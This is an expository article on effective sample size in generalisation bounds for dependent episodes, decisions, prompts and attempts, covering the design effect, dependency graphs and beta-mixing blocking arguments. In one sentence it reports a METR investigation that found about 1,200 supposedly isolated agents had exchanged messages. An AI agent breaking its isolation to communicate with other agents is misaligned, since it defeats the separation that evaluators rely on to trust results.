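# Effective sample size in generalisation bounds for dependent episodes and decisions

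## What a generalisation bound assumes, and what dependence changes

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a learned prediction rule may do on new data than on its training data. The limit tightens as the amount of training data grows, measured in the classical results by the number of independent examples.

Many learners train on sequences instead. A robot's log or a collection of recorded games consists of episodes, each one run of a task from start to end. Each episode consists of decisions, such as an action or a predicted token. Decisions in the same episode depend on one another. For example, a robot that has taken a wrong turn will see the wrong corridor for many steps afterwards. A log of 200,000 decisions therefore usually holds less evidence than 200,000 independent examples. The effective sample size is the number of independent examples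 that would give the same guarantee as the dependent data. Statisticians have used counts of this kind since the 1930s to describe the precision of an average. A generalisation bound needs a stronger version, because the bound has to hold for every rule the learner might have picked.

### The bound for independent examples

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets out the standard framework. A learner receives n training examples and picks a rule h from a hypothesis class H, the set of candidate rules that the designer chose before looking at the data. A loss function scores each prediction, here between 0 and 1. The training loss L̂(h) is the average loss of h over the n examples. The expected loss L(h) is the mean loss of h on a fresh example from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference L(h) − L̂(h). *Generalization bounds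 for learning under graph-dependence* (2022), a survey of one family of results for dependent data, keeps this definition of expected loss. In its setting, the training examples may depend on one another, but the test example is independent of them all.

The derivation starts with a single rule h, chosen without reference to the sample. Let Zᵢ be L(h) minus the loss of h on example i, so that each Zᵢ has mean zero and the average of the Zᵢ is the gap. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. Applied to the exponential of λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ), for any λ > 0, it gives

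P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) × E[e^(λZ₁) × e^(λZ₂) × … × e^(λZₙ)].

If the examples are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. Each factor is then at most e^(λ²/8), by a lemma of Wassily Hoeffding's for variables with mean zero and a range of length 1. The right-hand side becomes e^(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε. The result is Hoeffding's inequality:

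P(L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

A learner, however, picks its rule after seeing the sample, and a rule that wins on the training data has probably had some luck there. The usual remedy is to make the guarantee hold for all the candidates at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any rule in H has a gap of ε or more is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Call the acceptable chance of failure δ, set the two equal and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

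L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The bound depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so a learner can search through many rules with little increase in the bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory that derives the same bound, interprets ln|H| as the information needed to identify which member of the class the learner selected. Classes with real-valued parameters are infinite and need another measure of complexity. Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the common pattern as a gap of order √(d/n), where d is some complexity measure of the class. The sample size plays the same role in all these versions, so dependent data causes the same problem in each.

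The proof uses independence only once, to exchange expectation and product, and Seldin warns that the argument fails without it. Markov's inequality and the union bound also hold for dependent variables. If each example, taken by itself, has the right distribution, the training loss of a rule chosen in advance still has mean L(h) under dependence. Dependence changes how far the training loss can stray from that mean.

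### Two logs of 200,000 decisions

Two logs each contain 200,000 decisions. Log A has 2,000 episodes of 100 decisions, and log B has 200 episodes of 1,000. We write m for the number of episodes, T for the number of decisions in each, and n = mT for the total. We assume that episodes are independent of one another and that, within an episode, the dependence between two decisions k steps apart, measured in this section by the correlation between their losses, falls as e^(−k/10). The class has ln|H| = 50, or about 5 × 10²¹ rules, which is about as many as 72 yes-or-no settings can distinguish. The chance of failure is δ = 0.05.

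Someone who ignored the dependence would put n = 200,000 into the bound. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, the gap would be √(53.0/400,000), or about 0.012. A rule with a training error of 5 per cent would then have an expected error of at most about 6.2 per cent. Both logs give the same figure because the bound depends only on the total n.

Counting every row as an independent example can make the bound much too small. Suppose 1,000 independent examples are each copied 200 times, giving a file of 200,000 rows. The copies add no information. Every rule has the same training loss as before, and the rule the learner picks will do exactly as well on new data. Yet the bound falls from 0.163 at n = 1,000 to 0.0115 at n = 200,000, a fourteenfold improvement that comes entirely from the copying. Seldin sets the extreme case as an exercise, which is to find identically distributed coin flips whose average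 is always at least 1/2 away from its mean. One solution is to flip a fair coin once and record the result n times, since the average is then always 0 or 1, however large n is.

Logs of decisions lie somewhere between full independence and exact copies, so the natural next step is to measure how far along they are.

### The variance of a correlated average

Suppose n values each have variance σ². The variance of their average is σ²/n² times the sum of the entries in their correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of values. If the values are independent, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sum is n and the variance of the average is σ²/n. Each positive correlation off the diagonal increases that variance.

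Let the values come in groups of k, with correlation ρ between members of the same group and none between groups. Each row of the table then holds a single 1 and k − 1 entries equal to ρ, and the variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ is the design effect. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, coined the term in the 1965 book *Survey Sampling* for surveys that draw people in clusters such as households. Dividing n by the design effect gives Kish's effective sample size. For the copied file, k = 200 and ρ = 1, so the design effect is 200 and the effective sample size is the original 1,000.

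*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) applies the formula to 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each source, with a within-source correlation ρ of 0.6. The design effect is 12.4, so the 600 segments are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. As ρ approaches 1, the effective sample size falls to 30, the number of groups. The guide notes that ρ is rarely known precisely and can differ between subjects, and it recommends the number of groups as the safer reference when the claim concerns new subjects. This is sound advice for episodes too, though it can discard a lot of evidence when episodes are long.

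A constant ρ is a poor description of a long episode, whose first and last decisions may have little to do with each other. The simplest model for a sequence gives two values k steps apart the correlation φ^k, for some φ between 0 and 1. Far from the ends of the sequence, a row of the correlation table adds up to 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …), which equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). Hence

effective count ≈ n × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

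Zięba (2010), in *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data*, traces the underlying variance formula to 1935. Researchers in several fields, many of them in meteorology, independently derived the effective number of observations and gave it about ten names. G. V. Bayley and J. M. Hammersley called it the "effective number of independent observations" in 1946. The count exceeds n if neighbouring values are negatively correlated, but positive correlation is far more common in practice.

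In the running example φ = e^(−1/10), or about 0.905, and the factor (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) is 0.04996. The 200,000 decisions therefore have an effective sample size of 9,992, or about 10,000. The formula treats each log as one unbroken sequence, but correlation does not cross from one episode to the next. The exact sum, which gives lag k the weight (T − k)/T, yields a slightly higher effective sample size.

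| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes (m) | 2,000 | 200 |
| Decisions per episode (T) | 100 | 1,000 |
| All decisions (n) | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Bound on the gap if all decisions were independent | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| Variance-based count, one long sequence | 9,992 | 9,992 |
| Variance-based count, allowing for episode breaks | 11,100 | 10,092 |

Log A has a slightly larger effective sample size because new episodes begin more often in it. The difference is small because even 100 decisions are ten times the distance over which the correlation falls by a factor of e.

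Splitting every decision into ten smaller ones would raise n to two million without adding evidence about the average. Zięba shows that as readings are taken closer together over a fixed period, the effective count levels off at the length of the period divided by twice the correlation time. Here that is 200,000/20, or 10,000 again.

### Why this count does not fit a bound for a whole class

The variance calculation does not justify replacing n with 10,000 in the finite-class bound, which would give a gap of 0.051. It covers only the typical error of one average, and the bound concerns very rare errors of a great many averages.

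Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, shows the weakness. It limits the chance of a deviation of ε or more to the variance divided by ε². This is adequate for a single rule. Losses between 0 and 1 have variance at most 1/4, so an effective count of 10,000 gives a gap of 0.022 at δ = 0.05, against 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 independent examples. But the chance of failure falls only as 1/n under Chebyshev's inequality, whereas it falls exponentially in n under Hoeffding's. The union bound multiplies that chance by |H|. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this adds only a term proportional to ln|H| to the number of examples needed. Under Chebyshev's, the effective count would have to grow in proportion to |H|. For the class in the example, it would need to reach about 2.6 × 10²² before the guaranteed gap fell even to 1, which is no guarantee for losses between 0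 and 1.

Data can have the same variance as an independent sample and still have much heavier tails, so this is not only a shortcoming of the proof. For example, suppose we flip ten fair coins and, for each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of coins, record 1 if the set shows an odd number of heads and 0 otherwise. Any two records are independent, so all the correlations are zero and the variance formula gives an effective sample size of the full 1,023. Yet with probability 1/1,024 all ten coins land tails, every record is 0, and the average misses its mean by 1/2. If the records were fully independent, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the probability of such a miss by about 10^(−222). A union bound over 10²¹ rules multiplies the probability by 10²¹, which leaves 10^(−222) negligible but raises 1/1,024 far above 1, making the bound useless.

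The effective sample size also depends on the rule, because on the same data some rules make isolated mistakes and others fail in long streaks. If one rule's errors had correlation e^(−k/100) at lag k in a long sequence, its 200,000 losses would count as only about 1,000 independent ones. Measuring the correlation for one convenient rule and applying the result to the whole class is therefore risky. Selection increases the risk, because the learner looks for a low training loss, and the rules whose averages fluctuate most are the most likely to show one by luck.

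The effective sample size depends on the statistic, even for a single data set. *On Bartlett's test for correlation between time series* (Anděl and Antoch, 1998) examines the effective sample size that M. S. Bartlett proposed in 1935 for the correlation between two independent series. If the series have parameters φ₁ and φ₂, it equals n(1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂). With both parameters at 0.905, 200,000 pairs count as about 19,900, twice the figure for an average. Substituting Bartlett's figure for n can give wrong results even for the correlation, the statistic it was designed for. Anděl and Antoch cite simulations with 30 observations and both parameters at 0.9, in which the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level was 0.71, whereas Bartlett's figure gave 0.87. This error makes the test too cautious, but the method does not ensure that its errors will always be in that direction.

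Proofs that cover a whole class of models obtain the effective sample size differently. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models*, agree that n exaggerates the information in a time series, but they replace it with the number of blocks spaced far enough apart to treat as independent. The remaining dependence slightly raises the probability that the bound fails. Their proof needs a limit on the dependence between all events in the distant past and future, whereas a correlation describes only one pair of numbers at a time. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) combines the two approaches. It defines the effective size of an image by matching the variance of the averaged error, which makes the count easy to interpret, and finds that an image of n × n pixels with correlation range r holds on the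 order of n²/r² independent observations. Its guarantee for all classifiers in a class, however, relies on mixing bounds, which assume that distant parts of the data are nearly independent.

Experiments also suggest that one number cannot summarise a dependent data set for every purpose. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) compares models trained on artificial sequences with weak and strong dependence, all with an effective sample size of 2,000. The generalisation gap was about 76 per cent smaller at a correlation of 0.8 than at 0.2. This may be partly because the more strongly dependent sequences contained more data. By the formula for an average, an effective size of 2,000 requires 3,000 raw observations at 0.2 and 18,000 at 0.8. If so, the models learned something from the additional observations that is not reflected in the variance of a mean.

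### The two roles of the horizon

The horizon is the number of decisions in an episode over which reward or error is summed. It affects a guarantee in two opposing ways, and a bound for sequential data is hard to interpret without separating them.

With m fixed, longer episodes (larger T) supply more decisions to learn from, and the effective count also rises if the dependence fades within the episode. By the variance formula, each episode of log A is equivalent to between five and six independent decisions, and each episode of log B to about fifty.

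Longer episodes also give a rule more chances to make a mistake. A rule that errs on 1 per cent of decisions makes one mistake per episode on average when T = 100, and ten when T = 1,000. If its mistakes were independent, 37 per cent of the shorter episodes but almost none of the longer ones would be free of mistakes. The naive gap of 0.0115 per decision amounts to 1.15 additional mistakes per episode in log A and 11.5 in log B. Which log gives the better guarantee therefore depends on whether the guarantee is about a decision or an episode.

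The second role can be much more severe for a learner that must learn the effects of its own actions. Chaudhry and Ren describe a method that collects episodes by choosing every action at random, then uses them to estimate the value of each candidate policy (a rule for choosing actions). With two possible actions, a random episode of ten decisions matches a given policy throughout with probability 1/1,024. The number of episodes the method needs therefore grows as the number of actions raised to the power T, multiplied by ln|H|/ε². At T = 1 this reduces to the dependence on ln|H| and ε found in supervised learning. Without assumptions about the environment, the exponential growth is unavoidable, because a reward may be at the end of only one of the 2^T possible paths. This growth does not arise for logs A and B as long as the loss of every candidate rule can be computed from the recorded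 decisions, since each decision then tests the whole class.

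## Choosing the target and the independent unit

We have to decide what the guarantee should cover before we can count independent examples. "New data" can mean several things, and each meaning has its own independent unit. Suppose log A comes from a delivery robot that made 50 deliveries in each of 40 warehouses, with one delivery per episode. The last column of the table gives the finite-class bound for each number of units, again with ln|H| = 50 and δ = 0.05.

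| New data | Unit that limits the guarantee | Units in log A | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outcomes in the recorded situations | Decision | 200,000 | 0.0115 |
| New deliveries in the same warehouses | Episode | 2,000 | 0.115 |
| Deliveries in new warehouses | Warehouse | 40 | 0.81 |
| Deliveries under a changed policy | Episode that the new policy could also have produced | Depends on the policy | None from the count alone |

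In the top row, the robot meets the same 200,000 situations again, but random events such as wheel slips can turn out differently. The naive figure of 0.0115 is correct here only if a slip affects neither the other slips nor the robot's later situations, which is rarely true of a long episode.

A new delivery brings new situations, so decisions from one delivery no longer count as separate observations. The bound instead uses the average loss of each episode, which also lies between 0 and 1. Log B has only 200 of these averages, and its bound is 0.364. The two logs had the same bound under the naive count, but their bounds now differ by a factor of about three. Counting episodes is safe if the episodes are independent, though it can waste evidence.

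If the target is new warehouses, the 40 in the log must be a random sample from the same population as the new ones. A thousand more deliveries from each of the 40 would not lower the 0.81.

### How units come to depend on one another

Two examples depend on each other if they share something that could have turned out differently. Whether this matters depends on the target. If we hold the shared thing fixed, the examples may well be independent, but the guarantee then covers only that fixed case.

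A language model's attempts at one prompt are independent given that prompt, because the model uses fresh random numbers for each. All of them therefore count towards a guarantee about that prompt. For a guarantee about new prompts, they are partly redundant because they share the prompt's difficulty. Episodes of a game can likewise share a level or a random seed, which fixes the game's random events. If 2,000 episodes use only 100 seeds, a guarantee for new seeds rests on 100 independent units.

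All simulated episodes share the simulator. If the simulated floor has too much grip, that error affects every decision, and running more episodes only gives a more precise estimate of how the robot behaves on that floor.

A shared grader has a similar effect. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) study language models trained with a reward model, a learned grader that stands in for human judges. Their bound includes a term for the grader's error that does not depend on the number of prompts or attempts. It equals the grader's root-mean-square error on data like its training data, times √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how much the prompts and answers it now scores differ from that data. With an error of 0.1 and χ² = 3, the term is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

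Agents can also become dependent by communicating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. One agent's lucky discovery may then appear in hundreds of runs, so we can't infer the number of independent runs from the total.

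### Five hundred prompts with sixteen attempts each

Suppose a team records 16 attempts at each of 500 prompts, or 8,000 attempts in all, and the outcomes (success or failure) of two attempts at the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. This would happen, for instance, if the model solved half of the prompts about 15 per cent of the time and the other half about 85 per cent of the time. The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5. For estimating the success rate on new prompts, the 8,000 attempts are therefore equivalent to 8,000/8.5, or about 940, independent attempts.

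With G prompts, k attempts at each and a correlation ρ between attempts at the same prompt, where 0 < ρ < 1, dividing Gk by the design effect gives an effective sample size below G/ρ, however large k is. For G = 500 and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 1,000. The effective sample size is 500 with one attempt per prompt, 800 with four and about 985 with 64. One attempt at each of 8,000 different prompts would give an effective sample size of 8,000.

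The correlation ρ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, and it can change during training. If a model comes to solve each prompt either always or never, ρ is 1 and the count falls to 500. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to allocate compute in reinforcement learning for language models, reports a shift of this kind. On problems the model could already solve fairly often, training with 8 attempts per problem left success rates more polarised than training with 128 attempts and the same total compute.

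Tang and colleagues show how to divide a compute budget between prompts and attempts. If every attempt takes the same compute, their bound is tightest with one attempt per prompt. But an attempt at a new prompt may take more compute than another attempt at an old one, because the model has to process the new text first. If processing a prompt takes c times as much compute as generating an answer, the best number of attempts per prompt is roughly √(c × variance within prompts / variance between prompts). At ρ = 0.5 the two variances are equal, so for c = 16 the best number is about four.

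### One term for tasks and one for attempts

The figure of 940 describes the variance of one average. For a whole class of rules, the usual approach comes from meta-learning, the study of learners that train on many tasks to do better at new ones. The proof in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (2017) first bounds the error from having few examples within each task, then the error from having seen few tasks.

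Prompts and attempts allow the same split. Let L̄(h) be the loss that rule h would have on the recorded prompts if it made unlimited attempts at each. Then

L(h) − L̂(h) = [L(h) − L̄(h)] + [L̄(h) − L̂(h)].

The difference L(h) − L̄(h) comes from the luck of which prompts were in the sample, and it is an average of G independent terms. The difference L̄(h) − L̂(h) comes from the luck of the attempts. With the prompts held fixed, it is an average of Gk independent terms. Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to each, and allowing each a failure probability of δ/2, gives for every h in H

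L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2G)) + √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2Gk)).

For 500 prompts with 16 attempts each, the bound is 0.232 + 0.058 = 0.290. Counting all 8,000 attempts as independent would give 0.058. Even unlimited attempts per prompt would remove only the term in Gk, leaving 0.232. The meta-learning bounds in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) also have a task-level term that vanishes only as the number of tasks grows without limit.

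The two-term bound shows which kind of data is in short supply, but a tighter bound is available. The average loss over the 16 attempts at a prompt lies between 0 and 1, and the 500 averages are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly. This gives 0.230, which is less than the prompt term alone.

Neither calculation gives much credit for the extra attempts. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, does better. Write Λ for ln|H| + ln(1/δ). If the correlation within prompts is at most 0.5 for every rule in the class, the gap is at most

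√(Λ / (2 × 941)) + Λ / (3 × 500) = 0.168 + 0.035 = 0.203.

The variance-based count can appear in a bound for a whole class because the prompts are independent and their averages have thin tails. Such a bound requires the extra term in the number of prompts and an assumption about the correlation for all 5 × 10²¹ rules.

Language models add a complication, since each candidate model would write different answers to the same prompt. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, deal with this by treating an answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and a set of random numbers, so that the same random numbers can be used for every candidate model. Their bound has one term that shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts and another that shrinks with the square root of the total number of attempts. It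 replaces ln|H| with the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model, so they compressed that change heavily.

The bound was computed for a four-billion-parameter model in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The accuracy it guaranteed was within 6–11 per cent of the trained model's measured accuracy, and 9–51 per cent above the model's accuracy before training. With 64 attempts per prompt, the error from the attempts was negligible. The term that depends on the number of prompts was 7–8 per cent in the first three domains, which had roughly 440,000 to 505,000 prompts each, and smaller for database queries, which had 2.5 million.

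The choice of unit also matters for the database queries, where 2,544,390 questions concern only 16,583 databases, or about 153 questions per database. Treating the questions as independent may be reasonable if new questions will concern the same collection of databases. If a customer brings a new database, the unit is the database, and the term in the bound that depends on the number of prompts would be about twelve times as large. Zhu and colleagues say that their bounds do not hold for a new domain unless someone has labelled data from it.

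### Experiments with more tasks

A bound limits the gap in the worst case, but the number of tasks also appears to matter in practice. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments. Each environment is a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training. Accuracy rose with the number of training environments for all four models, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

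The experiment used one collection of each size, so the result for a single environment may partly depend on which environment was used. The test problems are also clustered by environment, so if results within an environment had a correlation of 0.3, the 2,500 problems would count as only about 160 independent ones when estimating accuracy on new environments.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 problems from four coding environments gave better results on mathematics tests than training on 20,000 from one. More tasks of a similar kind can also help. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), a model trained to operate a computer scored higher with 12,000 training tasks than with 3,000 or 1,400, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

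The evidence on attempts per prompt is more mixed. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) finds that raising the number of attempts from 1 to 64 improves test accuracy only slightly on two sets of mathematics problems. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), 5 and 64 attempts led to similar peak performance. Cheng and colleagues found larger benefits when they had enough computing power and enough problems. With 6,000 training problems, performance on new problems kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem, but with only 500 training problems it stopped improving at 256 attempts, and 512 led to overfitting.

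More attempts also make each training update less noisy, an effect that a generalisation bound does not account for. This may explain why extra attempts can help well after the effective count has levelled off. The result with 500 problems nevertheless fits the bound's main prediction that adding attempts cannot make up for a shortage of prompts indefinitely.

### Dependency graphs

Attempts fall into separate groups by prompt, but other data overlap in more complicated ways. Suppose five players sit in a ring and each plays one match against each neighbour. Each of the five matches shares a player with two others. If the players are a random sample and the target is matches between new players, the matches are neither independent nor divided into separate groups.

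A dependency graph describes such data. It has a point for each example, and lines placed so that any two sets of examples with no line between them are independent. If the points are coloured so that linked points always have different colours, the examples of each colour form an independent sample.

The ring of matches needs three colours, which suggests an effective count of 5/3, but a fractional colouring raises it to 2. If the matches are numbered 1 to 5 around the ring, the two matches in each of the pairs {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 5}, {4, 1} and {5, 2} have no player in common. Each match belongs to two pairs, so if every pair has weight 1/2, each match has a total weight of 1. The pairs' weights add up to 5/2, and no other choice of independent sets and weights that meets this condition has a smaller total. This minimum is the fractional chromatic number, χ_f, so the effective count is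 n/χ_f = 5/(5/2) = 2.

The count works in a generalisation bound because of an inequality that Svante Janson published in 2004. Janson first writes the whole sum as a weighted combination of sums over independent sets. The exponential of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the exponentials, so the rest of Hoeffding's argument can proceed within each set. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is

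P(L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2(n/χ_f)ε²).

The probability still falls exponentially, so the union bound works as before, and n/χ_f replaces n in the finite-class bound. If the 2,000 episodes of log A were matches from 400 separate rings, their effective sample size would be 800, and the bound on the gap would be 0.182 instead of 0.115.

Usunier and colleagues extended the method to infinite classes. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2009) extended it to PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover predictors that choose a rule at random. These bounds measure complexity by how far the data have moved the probabilities of the rules. The 2009 bound also divides the number of examples by χ_f.

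χ_f is computationally hard to find exactly for large graphs, but it has simple bounds. It is at least the size of the largest group of examples that are all linked to one another, and at most one more than the largest number of links any one example has. For the ring, these bounds are 2 and 3.

Ralaivola and colleagues link two examples only when that pair is dependent, but their proof needs all the examples in an unlinked set to be jointly independent. The 1,023 records made from ten coin flips are independent in pairs but not jointly, so a graph built from pairs would have no links and would wrongly give an effective sample size of 1,023. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* avoids this error with a stricter definition that compares whole sets.

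A dependency graph records whether examples depend on one another but not how strongly. With 500 prompts and 16 attempts at each, all the attempts at a given prompt are linked, so the graph's fractional chromatic number χ_f is 16 and the effective sample size is 8,000/16 = 500. It would still be 500 if the correlation between attempts at the same prompt were 0.01.

The effective count can also greatly understate how useful the data are for training. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) describes a method that combines 300 basic environments into tens of thousands of composite ones. Suppose each composite joins two basic environments, the training set contains all 44,850 pairs, and two composites are linked if they share a part. Giving linked composites different colours takes 299 colours, with 150 composites in each, just as a tournament in which 300 teams all play one another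 takes 299 rounds of 150 matches. The effective count for composites made from new parts is therefore 150, half the number of basic environments, and with 50 basic environments it would be 25. Yet in the paper's experiments, training on composites of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. Models seem to learn something useful from combined environments that a count of independent parts doesn't measure.

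In the extreme case, all the examples share one factor. Suppose a team has one grader who passes every attempt and another who fails every attempt, and picks one at random to grade all the examples. The expected loss over this choice is 1/2, but the average recorded loss is always 0 or 1. Every example is linked to every other, so χ_f = n and the effective count is one. The finite-class bound is then √(53.0/2), or about 5.1, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

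Real graders differ less than this, and a count of one may be far too pessimistic when the common factor is weak. But even a weak factor severely limits the effective sample size. By the design effect, 200,000 decisions with a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair would count as about 100. The remedy is to sample more graders or to limit the guarantee to the grader in use.

Any decision in an episode may depend on any other, so the graph links every pair of the 100 decisions in each episode of log A. This gives a count of 2,000, the number of episodes. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) extends the method to dependence that fades with distance in the graph. Only examples within some distance d of each other then need different colours. In a long sequence of decisions, d + 1 colours are enough, with each colour going to every (d + 1)th decision.

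## Turning dependent decisions into an effective count

Taking every (d + 1)th decision helps only if we know how much dependence remains after d steps. We can't determine this from correlation, as the ten coin flips showed, so the usual measure is the β-mixing coefficient, which takes account of every future event.

### The β-mixing coefficient

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. Now pick a moment in a sequence and consider everything that happens from k steps later onwards. Someone who knows the whole past would assign one distribution to that future, and someone who knows none of it would assign another. The coefficient β(k) is the total variation distance between the two, averaged over the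 possible pasts:

β(k) = E[max over A of |P(A | past) − P(A)|],

where A is any event at least k steps ahead. If the value differs from moment to moment, β(k) is the largest of them. A sequence is β-mixing if β(k) tends to zero as k grows.

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. If the chain is also stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, β(k) simplifies to the average distance between the state's distribution k steps after a known start and its long-run distribution (*Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes*, 2021).

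In the running example, suppose the robot stays in its current situation with probability 0.905 at each step and otherwise moves to a new one drawn at random from a very large number of possibilities. After k steps, it is still in the old situation with probability 0.905^k, or about e^(−k/10). If it has moved on, the past doesn't help predict where it is. So β(k) is almost exactly e^(−k/10). If the loss depends only on the situation, the losses of any fixed rule also have the correlation e^(−k/10) that we assumed earlier.

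### The blocking argument

The standard way to use β(k) in a bound is to compare the dependent sequence with a sequence of independent blocks, for which the classical theory holds. This method goes back to Sergei Bernstein in 1927, and Yu's *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (1994) applied it to whole classes of functions.

We cut the n decisions into 2μ blocks of a consecutive decisions each, so that n = 2μa, and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. Any two odd blocks have at least a decisions between them, and so do any two even blocks. The gap over the whole log is the average of the gap over the odd blocks and the gap over the even blocks, so if it is ε or more, at least one of the two is as well. We can therefore bound each half separately and add the two probabilities. All the data contribute to the training loss, but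 the effective count is μ rather than 2μ because we bound only one half at a time.

Next, we replace the odd blocks with independent copies, each with the same distribution as the original block, including the dependence inside it. Replacing one block changes the probability of any event by at most β(a), because everything in the earlier odd blocks happened more than a steps before. The first block can stay as it is, so the μ − 1 replacements change the probability by at most (μ − 1)β(a) in total. Replacing the even blocks in the same way adds at most another (μ − 1)β(a).

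The average loss of each block lies between 0 and 1, and the μ new blocks are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to them directly:

P(some h in H has a gap of ε or more) ≤ 2|H| × e^(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(a).

Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, proved a version that also covers infinite classes. Let the losses lie between 0 and M, and let the data come from a stationary β-mixing sequence. Choose any μ and a with 2μa = n and 2(μ − 1)β(a) < δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

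L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R_μ(H) + M√(ln(2/δ′) / (2μ)), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a).

The term R_μ(H) is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its rules can fit pure noise. To compute it, we take μ independent examples and give each a random sign, plus or minus. We then find the largest absolute value that the sum of signed losses reaches for any rule in the class, multiply it by 2/μ, and average over the signs and the examples. Both terms of the bound contain μ where the classical theorem has n.

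A second theorem in the same paper replaces R_μ(H) with an estimate computed from the data, using one decision in every 2a. The last term then becomes 3M√(ln(4/δ′)/(2μ)), and the amount subtracted from the failure probability to account for dependence rises from 2(μ − 1)β(a) to 4(μ − 1)β(a).

For the finite class in the running example we do not need R_μ(H). Solving the inequality above for ε gives

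L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ′)) / (2μ)).

### Choosing the block length

Shorter blocks give a larger μ but leave more dependence between blocks. Any a is allowed as long as 2(μ − 1)β(a) stays below δ, and a convenient choice is to let the dependence use up half of δ. For β(a) = e^(−a/10), this means solving

a = 10 × ln(2n/(aδ)).

With n = 200,000 and δ = 0.05, the solution is a ≈ 112. That leaves μ = 892 blocks, and the bound on the gap is 0.175. A block length of 107 would give 0.172. At a = 105, however, 2(μ − 1)β(a) reaches 0.052, which is more than δ, so the theorem gives no bound. It is therefore safer to choose a block that is a little too long.

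The variance-based count was about n/20, or 10,000. Blocking divides this by ln(2n/(aδ)), which is 11.2 here. This logarithm depends on δ, so the effective count falls as we ask for more certainty. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the block length rises to 214 and the count falls to 467. With independent data, the count would stay the same, and we would need only about 20 per cent more examples to keep the same gap.

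Some processes forget more slowly. Under polynomial mixing, which Mohri and Rostamizadeh call algebraic, β(a) = β₀/a^r for some positive β₀ and r. Letting the dependence use half of δ now gives

a = (2nβ₀/δ)^(1/(r + 1)).

For β₀ = 1 and r = 2, the block length is 200 and the count is 500, compared with 890 under exponential mixing. The gap widens with a larger n or a smaller δ. Ten times as much data multiplies the count by 8.4 under exponential mixing but by only 4.6 under this polynomial mixing. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the polynomial case needs blocks of about 7,400 decisions, which leaves fewer than 14 blocks.

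For polynomial mixing, Mohri and Rostamizadeh recommend μ = ½ × n^((2r + 1)/(2r + 4)) for a family of classifiers based on kernels, which are measures of similarity between examples. If r > 1, this choice makes both the bound and the probability lost to dependence approach zero as n grows. The formula is designed for the long run, however, and can fail badly at realistic sample sizes. For r = 2 and β₀ = 1, the lost probability is about 2n^(−1/8), so at δ = 0.05 the bound does not apply until n exceeds 6.6 × 10¹². A bound's burn-in is the amount of data needed before its stated rate applies. To compute a bound for a particular log, it is better to solve for a using the actual n and δ.

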